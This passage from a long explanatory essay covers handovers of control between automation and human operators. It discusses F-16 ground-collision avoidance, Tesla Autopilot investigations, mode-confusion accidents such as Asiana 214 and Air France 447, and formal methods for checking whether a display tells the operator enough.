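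1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, and must activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground automatically.

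Preventing collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose. The designers ranked avoiding unnecessary takeovers higher, so the system may sometimes fail to save an aircraft. A pilot who expects the computer to take the controls during an attack would probably want to switch it off.

A rough calculation shows how long the system can wait before acting. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second descends 125 metres per second. If it takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright, it loses about 190 metres. A 5 G pull-up then leaves roughly 4 G to curve the path upwards, so the turn radius is about 1,600 metres and the aircraft loses about another 210 metres. The system therefore has to act at about 400 metres, or about three seconds before impact. If it acted 10 seconds before impact, it would interrupt many pilots who were diving on purpose.

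*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) announced that the Air Force was beginning to field the system in autumn 2014. The retrofit had only just begun when, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported what was considered the fourth confirmed save. That pilot was unconscious and could not have responded to a request to intervene.

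*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the difference may be one later incident. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and claims the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

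All these figures come from organisations that built or bought the system. Some of the pilots, though not the unconscious one, might also have pulled up in time without it. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary takeovers, which a designer would need to know about to judge the second requirement. The record is still good evidence that a machine can safely take control from a person when the conditions are this easy to check. Terrain stays where the map shows it, and one manoeuvre works in most cases. A car would have to predict what other drivers will do, and stopping suddenly may cause a crash.

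### Controllers that call on a human

In the opposite direction, a designer has to work out when the machine should call for help. Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, showed how a computer could derive those moments from the specification. They set four criteria:

- **Monitoring:** the system can tell during operation, from what it observes, whether it should call the human.
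- **Minimal intervention:** it calls only when necessary.
- **Foresight:** it calls at least a set number of steps before a possible failure.
- **Conditional correctness:** as long as no call is due, the automated controller meets its specification.

The method builds on controller synthesis, in which a program takes a specification in temporal logic and either constructs a controller that always satisfies it or proves that none exists. The program treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment (everything else on the road), which the controller wins if the specification holds whatever the environment does.

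If no controller can always win, the program can construct a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment forces a failure. Li, Sadigh and their co-authors turn this plan into a list of situations in which to call the human:

1. Draw the counterstrategy as a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are moves.
2. Mark the situations from which the environment can force a failure in the next step.
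3. Find a set of environment moves whose removal cuts every path from the start to a marked situation. The cut must lie far enough ahead of the failure to give the required notice.
4. If there are several such sets, choose the cheapest. The cost of each move reflects how likely it is and how much a call at that point would burden the human.
5. Construct a controller that meets the specification provided that the environment makes none of the moves in the set. During operation, a monitor watches for those moves and calls the human if one occurs.

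In their driving example, an automated car has to follow a second car, keep it in sight and avoid collisions. A third car can pull between them and block the view. The automated car cannot prevent this, so no controller can guarantee that the specification will be met. With one step of notice, the method identifies the moves by the other two cars that could lead to a blocked view, and the system calls the driver when it detects such a move. The system never calls the driver if the third car stays out of the way.

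*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a survey of ways to deal with specifications that depend on the environment's behaviour, singles out this comparison of actual behaviour with a counterstrategy as the interesting idea. The comparison prevents alarms while the other cars are behaving normally, even if a failure is possible in theory. The survey also notes that a human can be asked for help only in some settings.

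Foresight conflicts with minimal intervention. If a step lasts one second and the driver needs 10 seconds, the system has to call the driver 10 steps ahead, when the third car may only be changing lanes two cars back. Most of those calls would prove unnecessary. The guarantee also ends when the driver takes over, so it does not cover a driver who responds late or steers badly. The example has only three cars on a small map divided into regions, and the number of situations grows very quickly as a designer adds vehicles or makes the regions smaller.

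### False and missed alarms

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the conditions rarely fail. Suppose a car is outside its operational design domain for one minute in every 1,000. Its monitor detects 99% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 1,000 minutes, the driver gets about one genuine alarm and 10 false ones. After that many false alarms, the driver may respond more slowly to a genuine one.

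The designer can move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the monitor misses more real failures. Adding a second sensor changes this tradeoff. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of hazards, each give a false alarm in 2% of safe situations, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for an alarm | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either sensor detects a hazard | 1% | 3.96% |
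| Both sensors must agree | 19% | 0.04% |

A second sensor therefore makes missed hazards more common if the rule requires both sensors to agree. The F-16's designers prioritized avoiding needless takeovers over preventing crashes, so they would presumably prefer the last row. The second row may be better for a monitor that only prompts a driver to look up.

### Conditions outside the monitor's view

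A monitor can check only what its sensors measure. Under Shakeri's permissive assumption, if a car has no smoke detector, its monitor can correctly report that the specification is true while the car drives into a smoke cloud. The formula compares the specification with the measured values, which may differ from the actual conditions on the road.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies its framework to landing an aircraft by camera, distinguishes two kinds of ODD monitoring. One checks high-level conditions such as the weather and the state of the vehicle. The other checks whether the input data fall within the ranges and distributions that define the model's domain. The boundaries checked by these two kinds of monitoring do not always match.

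A landing system might be approved for daylight and good visibility but trained on no images of runways with patches of melting snow. If it approached such a runway on a bright winter morning, every high-level condition would hold, but the image would be unlike anything in the training data. A monitor of the second kind might detect this, but it might also raise an alarm over a harmless novelty, such as fresh paint on the runway.

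The 2026 paper also identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that engineers may have no complete list of conditions for the monitor to check. They often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, so they train a model on examples instead. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes combining the operational design domain with an analysis of the causes of risk to improve estimates of uncertainty during operation. Such an estimate could supplement a yes-or-no verdict, but someone still has to choose the level of uncertainty at which control should change.

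A monitor may also depend on the same sensor as the system it checks. In March 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), expanded an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA was concerned that this software failed to detect glare, dust and other common conditions, or alerted the driver only immediately before a crash, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

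NHTSA linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more crashes. In many of the crashes it reviewed, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is to be expected when a monitor shares its system's errors, because dazzling light can hide both the car in front and the evidence that something is hidden. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents.

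These cases do not show how often the software fails, because they include only crashes. Crashes may also have been under-reported because of limitations in Tesla's data, according to NHTSA, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Jalopnik argues that radar would help, since glare and dust hardly affect it. As with faded lane lines, a driver who sees glare cannot tell when it requires a takeover.

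### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 miles per hour under Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It passed under the trailer, and the driver of the Tesla died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

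Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic, and the crash happened on a divided highway with ordinary junctions. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but the software did not enforce this restriction. The driver could use Autopilot wherever the car detected lane markings, if he met a few other conditions such as wearing a seat belt.

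The car used satellite positioning, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs to determine the type of road and the speed limit. It classified the undivided road where the trip began as "non-preferred", but the only consequence was a lower maximum speed, 5 miles per hour over the speed limit.

Blocking Autopilot on "non-preferred" roads would not have prevented the crash, because the software classified the crash road as "preferred". It apparently did so because the road had a median, although vehicles could cross the road at junctions. A useful rule would have had to test for limited access, which is closer to the condition that mattered, the absence of crossing traffic.

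NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip but detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. NTSB also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by permitting long periods of inattention and use contrary to Tesla's guidance. It recommended that makers of Level 2 systems add safeguards that limit use to the conditions the systems were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so.

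### Tesla's reply and a second crash

The other five manufacturers that received the recommendation sent replies that NTSB rated acceptable. Tesla never formally replied. During another investigation, it told NTSB that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

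Tesla was right that the driver of a Level 2 system must supervise it everywhere. But SAE International's definition of an operational design domain covers any driving automation system, and the manual set out such limits. In its reply, Tesla also assumed an attentive driver, although the main reason for enforcing the limits is that some drivers will not be attentive.

A similar crash had already shown the weakness of that assumption. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the site. The driver had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the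 first warning would have come after about 25 seconds. The check on the driver therefore had too little time to work, but a check of the road type could have prevented Autopilot from activating.

The crash also shows a drawback of requiring sensors to agree. Tesla's automatic emergency braking needed both the radar and the camera to detect an object, and their detections never matched. But Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the braking for crossing traffic, so a different rule might not have prevented the collision.

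NHTSA declined to develop the verification method that NTSB wanted. It said it would act if it found a defect trend or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. That policy suits parts that break, but Autopilot was working as designed in both crashes. NTSB listed NHTSA's failure to develop the method among the contributing causes of the Delray Beach crash.

### The Autopilot recall

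In a later investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. It conceded in its defect report that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla also disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

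The remedy was a software update. One problem it addressed was that drivers could switch on Autopilot away from highways. The update did not block this, but it made the car check the driver's attention more strictly when approaching traffic controls, such as traffic lights, on roads other than highways. It also enlarged the warnings, increased monitoring just after activation and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored alerts. Tesla still left the choice of road to drivers, which falls short of what NTSB had recommended in 2017.

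In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was an adequate remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) states that part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and that the driver could easily reverse that part. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine of them, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. NHTSA's preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

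The 20 crashes cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate without data on how far those cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would make it possible to compare crash rates. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether their drivers now use Autopilot only on suitable roads.

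## How operators lose track of the mode

An operator may not know that a monitor has changed the mode, even when the change comes at the right moment. The operator may believe the old mode is still active, or may know the new mode but expect the wrong behaviour from it. Both errors are forms of mode confusion.

Researchers first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors. In an editor with one mode for typing and another for commands, someone who forgets which mode is on may try to type a word and delete a paragraph instead. Nothing goes wrong until the user presses a key, and the damage is usually visible at once.

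Cockpit automation is hard to follow because it can change modes by itself and then fly for a long time without input. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that pilots with many modes to choose from must know more about the system and keep track of what it is doing. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing when the aircraft has left the expected mode and needs correcting.

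### How the confusion arises

In 1997 the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues identified six design features that had led to mode confusion in the past. Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, list them:

- The same input has different effects in different modes.
- The mode changes without a command from the operator.
- The system behaves differently in different modes.
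- The system limits the operator's authority, for example by not carrying out a command.
- A command has unintended side effects.
- The operator gets too little feedback.

Mode changes that the pilot did not command are common because many of them protect the aircraft. If the pilot of a Boeing 737 selects too steep a climb, the automation stops holding the selected climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe. Few designers would want to remove that protection, but a pilot who misses the change will still expect the selected climb rate.

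The same input can also have different effects. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, attribute the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore partly to this. The pilot put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the automation does not apply the altitude limits in the flight plan. One of at least three ways to activate the mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot apparently did not know the aircraft was that close, so an ordinary adjustment had an effect he did not expect. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

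Sometimes operators lose track of the mode because two modes look alike on the display. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but entered the vertical speed instead could descend almost four times as fast as intended.

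Two parties can also each believe the other is responsible for a task. On a ship with two steering consoles, the person at each may think the other is steering. Leveson's list doesn't cover this case well, because it describes features of the machine, and two people can make this mistake with a machine that is working as intended. It can also happen between a person and a machine, as at Williston, where the driver was not watching for crossing traffic and the car could not recognise it.

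Butler and colleagues instead group the sources of mode confusion into poor displays, needlessly complex automation and wrong mental models (operators' beliefs about how the system behaves). They write that traditional human factors research had concentrated on displays. A clearer display would help a pilot who has missed a mode change, but not one who reads the mode correctly and misunderstands what it does.

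### Airline pilots in simulators

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a training simulator for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it. Each pilot flew an hour-long route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while the researchers introduced tasks and questions chosen to expose gaps in what the pilot knew.

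Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots as a group did much worse on unusual tasks.

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | 16 of 20 omitted a necessary step |
| How would you leave the approach mode to avoid another aircraft? | 7 knew no way, and only 3 knew all three ways |
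| At what altitude does the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, become available? | 5 knew |
| Notice that the radio signal guiding the descent has failed | Some pilots took several minutes |

In the take-off question, the same input has different effects depending on speed. If the pilot pulls the throttle levers back below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push them forward again, but from 64 knots the levers stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who abandons the take-off at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the automatic throttles first. Sixteen pilots did not mention this step, and three of them realised they had left it out when the researchers asked about it directly. Some pilots could describe the relevant modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

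When the guidance signal failed, the only sign on the main display was that some markers disappeared. Pilots were looking straight at that display, but people find it hard to notice when something disappears.

Experienced pilots made some errors less often. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, at least once without activating a mode that would follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots treated the automation like a colleague, who would understand that a new altitude is an instruction to go there. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, so a thousand hours of ordinary flying had apparently taught pilots little about rare situations.

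The experiment measured pilots' knowledge more directly than their actions. They explained how they would abandon a take-off but did not have to do it. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. The study also presented, within an hour, problems that a pilot might not meet in years, so its error rates do not apply to normal flights.

### Where pilots look

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour in a simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of what was evidently the same experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles. During the flight, the researchers artificially changed the mode display to test whether the pilots would notice, and afterwards they tested the pilots' mental models.

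The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice that the automation had changed modes. Sometimes they looked at the display but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft.

Watching speed and altitude is a reasonable strategy, because those numbers show what the aircraft is doing. But it reveals a wrong mode only after the aircraft has started to behave differently, and only if the pilot knows what the numbers should be.

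Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that someone can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can know something without having looked. For example, a pilot may hear a change of thrust in the engines. A pilot's failure to look at the mode display is therefore weak evidence of confusion unless the researchers also test what the pilot knew.

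Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots did not detect 30–40% of changes on the mode display, although a green box briefly appeared around each new mode. Pilots probably expected many of those changes anyway, so the figure does not mean that a third of mode changes leave the crew confused.

### Drivers with two kinds of automation

Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft and fly in pairs, while a car's owner may learn its modes alone, by using them. BMW's 7 Series, for example, offered both a Level 2 system and the Level 3 Personal Pilot. The Level 2 system let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but required them to watch the road.

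A hands-free Level 2 system and a Level 3 system feel much alike to the driver, because the car steers in both. When a traffic jam clears, the Level 3 system issues a request to intervene. If the driver responds and then switches on the Level 2 system, the car soon feels as it did before, but the driver must now supervise it. A driver who goes back to reading has made a mode error, and the car's movements will not reveal it until something goes wrong. A cabin camera that tracks the driver's gaze could catch this error, because the car can apply a different rule in each mode about where the driver must look.

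To measure how often drivers make this mistake, researchers would have to let the same people use both systems and record what they do after each change. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), examines the related problem of how driver and automation share the steering at Level 2. In a simulator, 24 drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a country road. In each of the eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

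The experiment compared two designs. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. Under traded control, the driver got full control by turning the wheel with a force above a low threshold. Once the force had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took control back without an audible alert. Drivers could therefore change who was steering by relaxing their grip.

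The more drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers tended to feel that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also complained when the wheel resisted them. George and colleagues recommend making it easy for drivers to intervene, communicating what the automation is about to do, and allocating authority clearly.

All the participants were between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community, and the researchers had told them to expect failures. George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary. They measured whether drivers felt in control, which is different from whether drivers knew who was steering, because drivers can feel fully in control when they are not.

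A car's specification can already contain the conditions for mode confusion. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, report 52 state changes that failed at least one check of whether the system communicates its state to the driver. Only tests with drivers could show how many of the 52 would confuse anyone.

### The cruise ship Royal Majesty (1995)

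Official investigations of five accidents show what such errors can lead to outside the laboratory, and how differently a handover can fail.

In June 1995 the Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket on its way from Bermuda to Boston. According to the NTSB, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and doesn't account for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 34 hours, while the officers believed they were getting satellite positions. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it ran aground.

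The receiver had chirped for about a second when its mode changed, and afterwards its small display showed "DR" for dead reckoning. The officers could have found the error by comparing the position it gave with the one from the ship's separate radio navigation system. They also did not see a buoy where they expected one.

The system did not meet the requirement that both parties can observe the conditions for control. The autopilot depended on valid satellite positions, but its software did not detect that they had stopped. The officers could have found out but had no obvious reason to check. The only defined fallback for losing the signal was to continue on worse data.

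The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their inadequate training, and weaknesses in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. It also cited the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. Better training might have prompted someone to compare the two positions, but officers on watch the next day still could not have heard a chirp that lasted only one second.

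### China Airlines 140 (1994)

The first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying by hand on approach to Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which selects a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode. The crew then switched on the autopilot with that mode still active and kept trying to land. The first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, while the autopilot pushed it up by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface on the tail. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

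The crew knew the name of the mode but apparently believed that the first officer could override the autopilot by pushing on the control column. In go-around mode, pushing on the column neither stopped the autopilot nor disconnected it. The display showed that the mode was still active, and the trim wheel showed the position of the stabiliser, but no alarm warned the crew that the stabiliser had moved so far.

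The autopilot and the first officer were both controlling pitch, which broke the rule of one controller for each task. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also cited the crew's poor understanding of the automation and the captain's delay in taking over. Airbus had already recommended a modification that would let a firm push disconnect the autopilot, but China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft. After this accident and others, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, launched a study of how crews interact with the automation of large airliners.

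### Asiana 214 (2013)

A Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode he expected would help the plane descend, but because the target altitude was above the aircraft, the automation started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The automatic throttle then entered a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where they are.

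The pilot believed that the automatic throttle would still maintain the speed. Neither he nor the automation was controlling it, which again broke the rule of one controller for each task. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the aircraft hit a seawall just before the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The display showed HOLD, and all the pilots had the airspeed in front of them. The NTSB concluded that the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately and delayed abandoning the landing. It also found that a mode error was more likely because the automation was complex and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described it inadequately. Fatigue, poor supervision by the instructor and too little training in visual approaches also contributed.

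### USS John S. McCain (2017)

In a busy shipping lane near Singapore, the captain of an American destroyer ordered the crew to split steering and engine control between two neighbouring consoles. The helmsman was to keep the steering, and another sailor was to control the engines. During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the second console as well. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked, and the sailor at the second console did not know that he controlled it.

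The ship had needed a little right rudder to hold its course, so it began turning left when the rudder moved to the centre. The crew wrongly assumed that the throttles were linked. When they slowed down, only one of the two propeller shafts responded at first, which tightened the turn. The destroyer crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

Exactly one console controlled the steering throughout the first part of this sequence, so it would have passed the set-theoretic check from the opening section. But it did not meet the requirement that both parties can tell who has control. The consoles showed which one had control, but each sailor had to look for that information among many other items on a touchscreen. The change also came without an effective announcement. The steering system was in a backup mode that let one console take control without the consent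 of the person at the other.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the US Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Investigators also noted that the crew had slept little. A rule requiring the receiving sailor to accept control of the steering would probably have exposed the mistake immediately, even with a tired crew.

### Air France 447 (2009)

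Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers changed from "normal law", which prevents a stall, to "alternate law", which does not. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

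Nobody can be certain what the crew believed. The French investigation bureau, BEA, found that they never recognised the stall, and it considered whether they had mistaken its signs for excessive speed. A message on screen showed that the control law had changed, and one pilot read part of it aloud. The altitude was falling fast, and the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the readings, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall.

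The pilots had no advance warning that they would have to fly the aircraft when the autopilot disconnected. The system could hardly have given more notice once its sensors had frozen, so the pilots had to rely on their training to take over immediately. BEA found that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. It also cited poor coordination between them and confusing signals in the cockpit.

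This case is the weakest evidence of mode confusion among the five, because a crew that fully understood the change of control law might still have failed to recognise the stall.

### Is "mode confusion" just a label?

An investigator who knows how a flight ended can easily find the indication that the crew missed and call the omission "mode confusion". Used this way, the term only restates that the crew acted as if the system were in another mode, and it blames them as "pilot error" does, in politer words. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people often respond to a failure by blaming those closest to it for undermining a system that otherwise worked. Dekker and Hollnagel similarly argued in 2004 that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" often replaced explanations with labels.

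Sarter and Woods partly agree. They call situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities" and want researchers to study those activities, such as how people direct their attention.

Their main defence against the objection is that the same design features produce errors in experiments, where researchers choose the feature before anyone makes a mistake. The best test of this is *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014). They designed an autopilot based on several real ones, analysed a formal model of it, and found three mode changes that a pilot might miss. They then had 10 light-aircraft pilots fly a simulator scenario in which all three would occur.

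| Situation | What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off below another aircraft, close to maximum speed | Started to climb | 9 | At most 2 | 1 |
| Briefly exceeding maximum speed in a strong wind | Switched off | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Speeding up during a descent | Levelled off | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The pilots had studied all three behaviours, could explain them, and had practised recovering from each one in the simulator. They also knew the purpose of the experiment. Even so, most climbed towards the other aircraft without noticing. In the last situation, only one pilot said he had understood what happened, and the others thought the autopilot had failed. Ignorance of the rules can hardly explain this, because the pilots had recited them less than an hour before.

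The second situation shows how much attention matters. An overspeed alarm suppressed the usual alarm for the autopilot switching off, but everyone noticed the autopilot was off because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their target altitude. The first situation came during the busy climb after take-off, when the pilots were entering instructions from air traffic control.

Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had less experience with automation than airline pilots and that each situation should be tested under different workloads. They also had no comparison group flying an autopilot that announced its changes clearly. The experiment therefore shows that analysts can predict where pilots will have trouble, but not how much of the trouble came from the hidden change rather than the workload. An earlier formal analysis of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot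 also matched a surprise that real crews had experienced.

The objection holds for careless uses of the term, but not for the phenomenon itself. "Mode confusion" explains an accident if investigators can identify a specific design feature, a specific false belief, and some evidence beyond the accident itself that the operator held that belief. The Asiana 214 and John S. McCain accidents meet this standard because survivors described what they had thought, but Air France 447 does not clearly meet it.

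Designers can also look for such features before a crash. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis method for this purpose. The method covers the organisation around the operator as well as the software, so it suits a case like the John S. McCain, where training and procedures mattered as much as the touchscreens.

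### Confusion that someone catches in time

Investigators write reports about accidents and serious incidents, so they rarely learn about a pilot who selects the wrong mode, sees the speed fall and corrects the error within five seconds. Butler and colleagues cite a list, published by Aviation Week in 1995, of 184 incidents and accidents involving mode awareness. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing the number of flights and the number of confusions that never reached the list.

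Accident counts can't show which of two designs confuses people more. Suppose pilots of one aircraft misread the mode 1,000 times a year and catch 999 of the errors, while pilots of another misread it 100 times and catch 99. If each missed error causes an accident, both designs have one accident a year, although the first confuses its pilots ten times as often. The first aircraft's manufacturer should simplify the modes, but the second's might do more good by making errors easier to notice, since its pilots miss one in a hundred.

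Reports also describe only the day of the accident. Other crews may have missed the same HOLD indication on the 777 and landed safely because they were watching the airspeed. To compare the flights, investigators would need to know how often crews entered that mode unintentionally, and whether those who recovered noticed the display, the speed or something else.

Flight recorders could supply part of this information. An airline could search its data for modes that pilots selected and then cancelled within a few seconds, or for approaches on which the speed fell before someone added thrust. But a quick cancellation may mean only that air traffic control changed its instructions. Observers in the cockpit could ask the pilots which mode they had thought was active, though pilots who know someone is watching may check the display more often than usual.

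## Proving that the display tells the operator enough

Observers can study only cockpits that already exist, but a designer can look for problems earlier by writing down how the automation behaves and what its display shows, then having a computer search for situations in which the operator would form a false belief. The search can include combinations of events too rare to occur in a simulator session.

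### States, transitions and exhaustive search

A state machine describes a device as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* gives the example of a light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch can be up or down and the light can be on or off, so there are eight conceivable combinations. If both switches are down and the light is off at the start, only four of them can occur.

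A model checker is a program that finds every state the model can reach. It begins at the starting state, follows each possible event, and repeats this from every new state until no new ones appear. In each state, it tests a requirement the designer wrote. If the requirement fails, the program prints a counterexample, the sequence of events that led to the failure.

The requirement for the light might be that every flip of a switch changes it. The model has four states with two possible flips each, and all eight flips change the light. This proves that the model meets the requirement, but not that a real light does, since its bulb could be blown.

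The light is also a simple display. Someone who sees only the light can't tell which switch is up, because "on" covers two states. This is harmless on a staircase, but it would matter to an electrician whose safety depended on a particular switch being down.

### Degani and Heymann's method

Asaf Degani, of NASA, and Michael Heymann, of the Technion in Israel, developed a method that tests whether a display hides something the operator needs. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, describe its four parts:

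- **The machine** is a state machine that includes the states the operator never sees.
- **The task** is a list of groups of states that the operator must be able to tell apart.
- **The interface** consists of the controls and the display. It shows some events, hides others, and may give several events the same indication.
- **The user model** is a second state machine, which describes how the device works according to the manual, the training and the display.

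The method takes the machine and the task as given and checks the other two.

Their example is a vehicle's gearbox with eight internal states, grouped into low, medium and high gear. The driver changes gear with a lever, and the gearbox switches between the states within each gear automatically. Low gear has three states. Pushing the lever up shifts the gearbox to medium gear from the first two states, but to high gear from the third. A display that shows only the current gear is inadequate because the driver cannot predict from it what the lever will do.

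Heymann and Degani also propose a display that reports automatic changes, so that the driver can distinguish two parts of low gear. This can work only if the change into the third state looks different from the change into the second. If they look the same, a driver who sees the change into the second state may expect the lever to lead to high gear and get medium instead.

To check a design, a program runs the machine and the user model together. Each state of the combined model pairs a machine state with a user-model state. Both models move when the display shows an event, but only the machine moves when the event is hidden. Heymann and Degani look for two kinds of faulty pair. In an error state, the user model indicates the wrong group. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the display reports but the user model does not contain. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant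 Mode Confusions*, mention that Degani and Heymann also look for augmenting states, in which the user model contains a change that the machine cannot make.

### A ship with six states

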